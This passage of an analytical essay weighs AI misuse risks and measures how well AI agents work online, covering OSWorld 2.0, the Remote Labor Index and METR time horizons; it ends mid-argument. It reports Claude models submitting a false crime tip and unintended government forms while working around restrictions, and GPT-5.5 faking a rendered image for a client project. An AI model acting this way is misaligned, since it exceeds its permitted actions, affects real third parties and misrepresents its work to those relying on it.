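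The unreliability of agents also protects against some kinds of misuse more than others. A fraudster running 10,000 copies of an agent may not mind if almost all of them fail, but someone breaking into a company's network has more to lose. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues, in Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, that an attacker cannot give an agent broad access and walk away. If the agent scans the wrong network or contacts a victim, it may leave evidence that leads to an arrest. In a laboratory, one bad instruction could waste weeks of work and materials that are hard to replace.

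People who doubt the danger think that a lack of knowledge seldom stops an attack. Cybercrime also takes organisation. In a typical email fraud, someone has to choose victims, write a convincing message, steal a password and use it before the victim notices. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that each of these steps can look innocent to an AI model, because only the attacker knows how they fit together. They conclude that the main defences should be in tools such as email filters and browsers, which can stop an attack whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

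The need for organisation is a weak reason to doubt the danger if we assume that an AI agent can use the internet as capably as a competent person. Such an agent could plan and carry out the steps of an attack, and copies of it could divide the work as a criminal gang does. The remaining deterrent is the risk of arrest, which deters fewer attackers in countries that will not prosecute them.

The need for physical work is a stronger objection, because it remains even if agents can do everything online. To make a biological weapon, someone would need materials, access to specialised equipment and enough tacit knowledge to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments can make these steps harder for everyone, with or without AI, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. But these barriers protect people only where somebody maintains them, and nearly all the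 DNA suppliers in the study that Amodei cites failed to do so.

Lack of motive may be another limit, and even Amodei considers it the strongest objection. Schneier replies that AI lets people skip the training that usually instils professional ethics. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in their reply to Thompson that widespread terrorism followed the invention of dynamite, so some people did use an easier means of killing once they had it. But they could use dynamite directly, while someone with instructions from an AI system would still have to do the laboratory work.

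### Whether defenders get the tools first

Sceptics also argue that better AI helps computer defenders at least as much as attackers. In the same reply, Narayanan and Kapoor point to *fuzzers*, programs that feed huge numbers of unusual inputs into software to find flaws. Fuzzers have long been able to find flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Even so, they became mainly a defensive tool, because software makers could run them on their own code before release and had fuller access to it than any outsider. Narayanan and Kapoor expect language models to follow the same pattern if defenders use them.

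Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta before co-founding a security company, argues in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that AI has so far favoured defenders. Companies can use it to fix bugs in bulk and to watch networks more closely than people could. The "cyber Pearl Harbor" that people have predicted since the early 2000s has not happened. But he does not treat this as a guarantee, and expects governments to turn open-weight models into cyber weapons worth billions of dollars. The British official whose warning gave the Global Security Mag article its title expects attackers to gain more than defenders.

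Defenders may differ from one another more than either side's general claim suggests. Suppose a new AI model finds a flaw in widely used software, and six months later criminals get a model that can find it too. A bank that installs the repair within a month is safe, but a hospital that takes a year is exposed for six months, even though defenders had the tool first. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and that OpenAI's grants for cyber defence and similar programmes are not enough. They also recall a brief period on the early internet when attackers had a large advantage and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Their position allows for serious damage while defences catch up, so it is less reassuring than the word "normal" suggests.

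### Do AI companies gain from alarm?

Some critics say that AI companies exaggerate the dangers for commercial reasons. A frightening product sounds powerful, which helps attract investors, and strict rules may burden smaller competitors more than the largest laboratories. When Amodei proposed legislation in November 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes an industry shaping regulation to suit itself.

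The charge is a fair reason to examine who would benefit from a proposed rule, but a danger can be real even if the law proposed against it favours large companies. Someone who agrees with Sacks could support rules that small developers can afford, or public spending on defence, which Narayanan and Kapoor prefer.

Trump went further in September, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, though he still opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The November remarks accept that some risks are real. The September remark was about human extinction, which a person could dismiss while still worrying about a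 broken hospital network or an engineered virus.

A motive to exaggerate makes a company's warning less informative, but does not make it false. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. A company that would gain from a warning would issue one 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not. Its warning should raise the observer's estimate only to about 22%. An organisation with nothing to gain might also warn 90% of the time if the danger were real, but only 30% of the time if it were not. Its warning should raise the estimate from 20% to about 43%. Neither warning is a reason to lower the estimate.

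A company's motives matter most when outsiders cannot check its evidence. Two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set the company's claims about AI improving itself beside its plan to seek a $1.4 trillion valuation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as they once would have in two. It attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic removed from the public report the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. That could be a good reason, but readers have to take much of the estimate on trust.

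Not everyone who works for an AI company encourages alarm, though a simple theory of commercial motive would predict that they all would. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity calls the debate about self-improving AI "unfocused, extreme, and dramatically oversimplified". The same post reports that another OpenAI employee and one from Google DeepMind were sceptical of METR's findings. However, employees of rival companies may have their own reasons to doubt Anthropic's progress.

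Many people who warn about AI have no stake in AI companies. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies do not sell AI models, and neither does Schneier, who opposes relying on the companies' own guardrails. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have spent years criticising exaggerated claims about AI, agree that it poses misuse risks. Government agencies may have their own interests, such as larger budgets, but these differ from a company's interest in its share price. However, the Five Eyes statement concerned only hacking, so it is not evidence that AI agents will use the internet as capably as people or that AI will help someone make a biological weapon.

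### What would settle the disagreement

| Premise | Doubt | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents reach human parity online within about five years | Agents can do most tasks once but cannot do them dependably | Repeated trials of ordinary tasks on live websites, comparing agents with people on both the number and the seriousness of mistakes |
| 2. The skills that make an agent useful also serve an attacker | An attack also requires coordination and avoiding arrest | Tests of complete attacks on well-defended networks, including whether defenders notice |
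| 3. Such agents reach people who mean harm | Few people with access want to cause mass harm; most sceptics accept that access will spread | How far open-weight models trail the best ones, and how often people seriously attempt misuse |
| 4. The remaining obstacles do not stop everyone | Materials, equipment and practical skill stop nearly everyone | Trials in which beginners attempt harmless but comparable laboratory work with and without AI |
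| 5. Defences adapt too slowly | Defenders get the same tools first and know their own systems better | Whether repairs reach hospitals and other weak targets before attackers exploit the flaws, and whether losses rise |

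## How well AI agents use the web now

The case for severe harm starts from the premise that AI agents will be able to use the internet as well as people within about five years. In December 2026 they could not yet do so, though they were much closer than a year before. Agents can use the controls of an ordinary website, but on long tasks they often forget an instruction or fail to check the result. On a test of real freelance projects, the share of their work that a client would accept rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026.

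These benchmark scores are easy to misread. AI companies publish results from different versions of the same test, and giving credit for partly finished work can more than double a score.

### A longer test of computer use

OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, gives an agent an instruction and a virtual computer. A program then checks whether the files and settings are as they should be. The typical task takes a person about two minutes. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, an improved version of the benchmark.

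The research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators thought short tasks made agents look better than they were, so in June 2026 they released a harder benchmark, described in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). It has 108 workflows, such as applying for a visa, filing an insurance claim or editing a video. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and about 70% take more than an hour. Companies rarely publish their real workflows, so the benchmark is a careful imitation of office work rather than a sample of it. A small group of trained annotators wrote roughly nine in ten of the workflows, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own work experience.

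The agent works on a computer that already seems to belong to someone, with files, messages and account records that are consistent with one another. The researchers host 31 websites, including imitations of email, banking and team-chat services. In ten of the workflows, something changes while the agent is working, such as a new email arriving. A few workflows also leave out a fact that only the user knows, and the agent can ask for it from another AI model that plays the user.

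At the end, software compares the state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per workflow on average. *Full completion* requires the agent to pass every checkpoint, while the *partial score* gives credit for each one passed. An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints would get a partial score of 96%, but the workflow would not count as complete.

### One expense claim

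In one workflow, the user asks the agent to submit a travel claim in ExpenseFlow, an old-fashioned company portal. The agent has to read the company's guidelines, which are already open on the screen, to learn which account codes to use and which documents to upload. It then collects receipts and electronic tickets from the user's email, works out the right amounts from messy paperwork, and matches them to charges in the user's bank account.

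The portal also requires employee details that the user has not supplied but that the agent can find in an earlier expense report. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain, so the agent has to revise the form and recheck its earlier decisions. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, and the agent should ask the user about it before submitting.

No single click in this workflow is difficult, but an agent that read the inbox only once, at the start, could fill in every box and still submit the wrong claim. It would earn a decent partial score, but the accounts department would send the claim back. Full completion is usually a better guide than partial credit to whether an employer could let an agent work unsupervised, although it is too strict when the agent misses only a trivial checkpoint.

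### Where the agents went wrong

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the short tasks but fully completed only 20.6% of the long workflows. With partial credit, it scored 54.8% on the long workflows. Because a completed workflow counts as 100%, the ones it did not complete must have averaged about 43%, so on average it fell well short of finishing them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% and scored 49.5% with partial credit.

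The models did much worse on longer workflows. GPT-5.5 and the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the same comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

The agents dropped constraints that the user had stated, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They seldom failed because they could not click the right button or write the necessary code. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and fixing mistakes. One agent saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes free, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and ran out of storage. Another published a software project without noticing that one file contained a secret access key.

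Newer models may be better at asking for missing information. Scale Labs, which runs AI benchmarks for the data company Scale AI, has a separate test of whether agents notice that information is missing and ask a useful question about it. In October 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder scored 79.7 out of 100 on this test and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. But the test is designed to provoke questions, so a model that does well on it could still fail to ask one two hours into an expense claim.

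A human worker would not score 100% on OSWorld 2.0 either. The researchers accepted each workflow only after two people had completed it. This showed that the work was possible, but not how often an ordinary office worker would pass all 27 checkpoints on the first attempt, which is the rate an agent would need to match.

### What the newer scores measure

Scores have risen quickly since June, but most published figures are partial scores, and the tasks have changed. Steel.dev, which keeps an OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, warns that the August release changed the tasks and grading. OpenAI's figures from that release use an "offline" subset, which leaves out the online tasks. Anthropic then used a newer version, OSWorld 2.1, in its comparison table for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November.

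| Model | Version and tasks | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0, June release, all tasks | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0, run by Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, August release, tasks and grading modified by Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.0, August release, offline subset | – | 72.6% |
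| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1, offline subset | – | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1, offline subset | – | 83.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline subset | – | 89.3% |

Only the last three rows of the table allow a fair comparison between models, because they use the same test version, subset and metric. Changing the version can shift a model's score by several points. GPT-6 Astra scores 6.9 percentage points higher in its second row than in its first, and Fable 5.1 scores 5.6 points higher. Comparing Fable 5.1's 77.9% with Fable 5.2's 89.3% therefore suggests an improvement of 11.4 points, but the gap is only about half that when both models take the same test.

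Comparing Opus 4.8's 20.6% with Fable 5.2's 89.3% would be a worse mistake, because the first figure counts only fully completed workflows and the second includes partial credit. The workflows that Fable 5.1 left unfinished on version 2.0 scored about 62% on average. If Fable 5.2's unfinished workflows averaged between 62% and 80%, it fully completed roughly 47% to 72% of all workflows. That would be a large advance on June, but someone would still have to check the work.

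Safeguards can also lower a model's score on tasks it is able to do. Vellum, which makes tools for AI developers, notes that Anthropic's models received a zero in the Fable 5.1 comparison wherever their safeguards stopped them.

It is harder to judge how well GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, uses the web. The launch charts that Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* cover law, science and coding, but not OSWorld, so GPT-6 Astra's scores remain the best guide to how well OpenAI's models do this kind of work.

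Agents have also become faster and cheaper. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on the offline subset, compared with about 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.8's attempts in June cost about $72 each, or roughly $350 per completed workflow. Steel.dev lists a later agent from Simular that completed 28% of workflows at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed workflow. An employer would also have to pay someone to check which attempts succeeded.

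### When the marking is wrong

Some recorded failures are not the agent's fault. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five older benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models judged every attempt from its screenshots and recorded actions. Two groups of people then independently reviewed every attempt on which the models disagreed and a sample of the rest.

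Reviewers checked 150 verdicts that an agent had failed a task and found that 15.3% were wrong. In 10.7% of cases, the agent had done the task but the scoring program rejected a valid answer. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. For example, one task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery data. With only 150 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 22%. The rate also varied between benchmarks. The reviewers found no wrong verdicts among 24 attempts on WorkArena, which tests how well agents use office software.

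Correcting these errors would raise low scores more than high ones, because low scores have more failures to correct. An agent with a score of 90% would gain about one point. If the audit's 10.7% also applied to OSWorld 2.0, which Dong and colleagues did not examine, Opus 4.8's full completion rate would rise from 20.6% to about 29%, a substantial increase but still a weak result. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it could not find attempts that were wrongly passed.

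Faulty planning and not noticing the results of an action were more common among the genuine failures than clicking the wrong thing, which supports XLANG Lab's diagnosis.

### Copies of websites and the real web

XLANG Lab built copies of websites because experiments on real ones are hard to repeat. Companies change their pages, block automated visitors and keep records that a researcher cannot reset between attempts. An agent working for an ordinary user has to deal with all three problems.

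Logins are a common difficulty. Researchers can sign an agent in to a copy of a website before the test begins, but on the real web passwords expire and sessions time out. Dong and colleagues add that the same click can have different effects depending on who has signed in and what they did earlier.

Bot blocking can stop a task. In the audit, 5 of the 23 failures from AssistantBench, which uses the open web, were broken tasks. An agent looking for a place to eat got an error on one search engine and then a CAPTCHA on another. Most people would have solved the CAPTCHA and carried on. An agent that could get past it might still have to wait for the user's permission if its developer followed OpenAI's advice.

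Payment and identity checks pose a different problem because they are meant to establish that a particular person is present. If a bank sends a code to a customer's phone, an agent cannot continue unless the customer shares the code or has given the agent access to the phone. A site might also ask for a passport photograph or a live picture of the customer's face. An honest user can help with these steps in a few seconds, but an agent that needs such help has reached parity only if the definition allows a person to stand by. At least one OSWorld 2.0 task, quoted by Steel.dev, does not test these steps, because the agent chooses a hotel suite, "stopping before the user enters personal information".

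Agents have less trouble when they only need to read. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take up to 20 minutes of his time a month. The task resembles a smaller version of Suleyman's $100,000 test. Fable 5.2 considered 22 ideas and chose a news service for people who sell equipment to local governments. To write the first issues, it read public meeting agendas from 201 cities and counties. It also wrote a marketing plan and proposed prices, though Suleyman's test would require it to find customers and collect their money.

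Mistakes on the real web also affect other people. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) describes a case from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks for randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, but the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them almost three months later. In a separate case, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

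In Philadelphia, Claude Haiku 4.5 was able to use the website but failed to recognise that a form on a real site goes to real people. Anthropic says that most of the incidents involved "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The same tendency would be useful on a site with a broken menu, so it may be difficult to train it away without making agents give up too easily. Anthropic is changing its training and has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The suspension prevents further accidents of this kind, but the company will also learn less about how its models behave on real sites.

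Agents are closer to website parity, the ability to operate any site a person can, than to the other two kinds of parity, but they have not fully reached it. They come near it on short tasks on sites that let them in. They still make too many mistakes on long tasks, and they cannot get into some sites without a person's help.

### Work that someone paid for

Remote-work parity requires an agent to finish the work that employers pay remote workers to do. Scale Labs and the non-profit Center for AI Safety developed the Remote Labor Index, which tests part of this. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, its 240 projects come from experienced freelancers on the job platform Upwork and include architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web applications. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

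Each agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version of the work. Three trained evaluators compare the agent's version with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. A human would probably also score below 100%, because a second freelancer would not always match the first.

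The best agent scored only 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025. In the early analysis, nearly half of the failed projects were of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete. Some included videos that ended too soon, or pictures of a house whose design changed from one image to the next.

By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached about 16%. Clark (2026) gives 16.1% in *Import AI 464*, while Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* both give 15.8%. In late October, Scale Labs ranked Anthropic's Opus 5.5 first at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra second at 20.8%. Anthropic then reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The scores for older models in Anthropic's table match Scale Labs' October ranking, which appeared before Fable 5.2 was released. On a set of 240 projects, going from 2.5% to 41.3% means going from 6 acceptable projects to about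 99.

Some of the early improvement came from changes in how the researchers ran the agents, not from better models. At launch, they allowed each agent $30 of computing per project. By July they allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. They also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. An employer could use the same setup, so the gain is real. But at July's success rate, spending up to $150 on an attempt that would probably fail made little sense when a freelancer charged $200.

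The evaluators have to be human because AI judges accept too much bad work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. One project asked GPT-5.5 to build a 3D model of a bathroom and render a realistic picture from it. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and faked the picture with an image generator. Anyone who opened the 3D model in the right program would see the difference, but AI agents are bad at operating such programs.

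In OSWorld 2.0, agents did worse on longer tasks, but on the index's freelance projects, their success did not fall as the human working time rose. A current model can write code in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music. So how long a task takes a person is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it, at least across such varied work.

Even a score of 100% on the index would not show that AI agents can do remote work as well as people, because the index excludes projects that involve dealing directly with clients and work whose results take a long time to judge. A claims handler who spends three weeks chasing a missing document, for example, does both kinds of work.

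The research group Epoch AI came closer to testing a whole job by giving six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2's average grade was 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 65%, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so letting them check their own work would be risky.

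Epoch is a small organisation that does unusual work, and a less demanding employer might have accepted more of the agents' results. Still, its test and the Remote Labor Index both indicate that agents cannot yet do remote work as well as people. They can do a large and fast-growing share of the separate tasks that make up remote work.

### Specialists' work

Expert parity requires agents to match specialists in each specialist's own field. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 tasks contributed by experts in 55 occupations, including finance, law and manufacturing. It is broader than OSWorld 2.0 because agents can often use code or connect directly to software instead of clicking through screens. XLANG Lab found that graphical software was the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks.

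When the Agents' Last Exam benchmark appeared in June 2026, GPT-5.5 came first with a pass rate of 24.0% and a mean score of 42.8%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. The College Fix reports that every leading agent the researchers tested scored 0% on the hardest of the benchmark's three levels.

Later models have done better. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%, according to Tabbit's summary of OpenAI's results. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2. The November comparison uses partial credit, so it should not be compared with June's pass rates. The two leading models' scores also cover different numbers of tasks, 122 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 113 for Fable 5.2, because the organisers excluded nine of Fable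 5.2's tasks in which a different model had stepped in.

The same article includes a measure of reliability from another benchmark, in which models answer questions using real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

Agents match specialists on some tasks, but not across the range of work that specialists do online. Mollick thought a video that Fable 5.2 made entirely in code was as good as one a human expert would make the same way. He defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as similarly uneven, since it can solve extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted.

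## Whether the trend can be projected five years ahead

The scores for long workflows and freelance projects go back little more than a year, which is too short to support a five-year forecast. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a longer record that begins with models from 2019, but it covers software work rather than the use of websites. METR measures a task's length by the hours a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. By November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

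If that pace held for five years, AI systems could complete tasks that would take a person 1,400 years of work. At the slower pace that METR reported in 2025, they could complete tasks that would take a person about five years.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measured how long people take to complete tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files was a shell script, took seconds. Converting data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took eight hours. The people had about five years' relevant experience on average, and their timed attempts totalled more than 2,500 hours. For most tasks, METR defined the length as the geometric mean of the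 times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and software marks the results. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The *50% time horizon* is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. On METR's original tasks, each doubling in length divided an agent's odds of success by about 1.8 on average, which gives a simple formula:

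odds of success = 1.8^*d*, where *d* = log₂(time horizon ÷ task length)

An agent with a 27-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task. Its chance is about 64% on a task half as long and about 36% on one twice as long.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent may be much more reliable on some than on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

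### How the doubling time fell

In March 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but the doubling time was already getting shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months.

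METR then had trouble finding tasks long enough to test new models, because most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5 to 66. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used new and longer tasks. It found horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes five doublings, which happened in about 20 months, or four months each. The seven-month trend would have predicted a horizon of about six hours, so it would have been a poor guide even to the end of 2026.

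### The five-year projection

Projecting the trend takes one line of arithmetic:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time)

The table starts from 27 hours in December 2026 and counts a year as 2,000 working hours. The five-month row shows a pace between METR's two estimates.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 60 months | Horizon in December 2031 | Passes one work-month (167 hours) | Passes one work-year |
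|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 16.7 | About 1,400 work-years | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 5 months | 12 | About 55 work-years | January 2028 | July 2029 |
| 7 months | 8.6 | About 5 work-years | June 2028 | July 2030 |

Roughly halving the doubling time multiplies the final horizon by more than 270. The dates for shorter tasks differ much less. For one-month tasks, the dates in the fastest and slowest rows are only nine months apart, and both are earlier than Kwa and colleagues' projection of late 2028 to early 2031.

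It is hard to say what a task of 1,400 work-years would be. METR counts only work that nobody could easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems would count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task. A better example would be a computer program that takes 280 engineers five years to build, where each part depends on decisions about the others. No single person could build it, so METR could never time someone doing it. Much of the time on a project that size is also spent waiting for tests, customers and colleagues, and a more capable agent would not necessarily shorten those waits.

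The figure makes more sense as a sign that task length would no longer limit AI systems on this kind of work. Five work-years would also be enough, since few people spend longer on a single task at a computer. The doubling time therefore affects when agents could handle tasks long enough for human parity online more than whether they could do so by 2031. That conclusion holds only for software tasks like METR's at a 50% success rate.

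### Artificial tasks and few people

Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the best-known attack on the trend, argues that METR's benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace office workers. Software marks every task, so each must have an answer a program can check. The tasks don't involve negotiating or competing with anyone, and few penalise mistakes or require the agent to use a scarce resource carefully. Someone organising a business trip online may face all of these difficulties in an afternoon.

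Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. If that pattern continues, agents will still reach any given level on real work, but later than on METR's tasks.

The November results are less reassuring about work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving at hard-to-score work, but the 3.6-month doubling time comes from tasks with checkable answers.

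AI systems may have improved unusually fast at those tasks because the tasks suit *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. A program can quickly check a million pieces of code, which isn't possible with research plans. Epoch AI also found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to other areas.

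Witkin also complains that METR timed too few people and that they were a biased sample. In the 2025 study, 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, an average of fewer than three successes per task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to test how much this matters, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift the projected dates by only about four months.

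The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. This possible bias remains untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check it. Even small errors in the doubling time matter over five years. A doubling time 10% longer than 3.6 months would reduce the final horizon from 1,400 work-years to about 500, and one 10% shorter would raise it to about 5,000.

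### What one doubling is worth

A more basic objection applies to every benchmark. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI capability with equal steps, like degrees Celsius. Scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Without such a scale, Lewis thinks, we cannot say whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down.

A two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task but need not be twice as hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the relationship between task length and difficulty using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI barely rose as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold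 increases.

The projection is weaker because nobody has timed enough long tasks to know how difficulty changes between a month's work and a year's. Progress might slow if long projects require skills that short ones don't, such as remembering why a team rejected an idea six months earlier. It might speed up if an agent that can plan, check and correct a month's work already has most of the skills it needs for a year's.

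Lewis's objection matters less if the question is about a particular task rather than capability in general. An employer who wants to know when an agent can do a 40-hour job only needs to know when the horizon passes 40 hours on that kind of job.

### Success half the time

An employer would also want more than a 50% chance of success. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success was about five times shorter than at 50%, but grew at a similar rate. If the same ratio held now, the models with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would be 80% reliable on tasks of about five and a half hours. The 80% horizon would reach any given length about 8 months after the 50% horizon at the faster pace, or 16 months after it at the slower one.

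METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A rough estimate from the curve's formula is that the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about eight minutes. Closing that gap would take nearly eight doublings, or 28 months at the faster pace and 54 months at the slower.

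An AI system could match people without a 99% success rate on every kind of task. The skilled people in METR's 2025 study succeeded in only about half of their attempts at the longer tasks, although METR says many of those failures had causes that don't apply to AI models. An agent that succeeds at half of its difficult software tasks may therefore be closer to human performance than it appears. People seldom fail at routine online errands, so the 99% horizon is a better comparison for those.

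### Evidence from inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish data on how well agents do their researchers' actual work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the futurist Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that charts like METR's are badly misleading. He estimates the agents' 80% horizon, which is how long a task would take a person if agents complete it 80% of the time. His estimate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting its data for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart and general benchmark scores are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google one.

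Much of the gap may arise because METR mostly times people who are new to the code they are working on. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors new to METR's own code took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers to fix the same problems. If the company figures reflect the speed of experienced researchers, adjusting for a difference of that size would leave a gap of roughly two to eight times.

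A constant gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and on real work would only delay the forecast. Even a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take 18 months at the faster pace and just under three years at the slower one. Naam accepts this arithmetic but argues that agents are improving much more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, so the gap is growing, which would undermine the projection.

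OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, has the figures that matter most for this argument:

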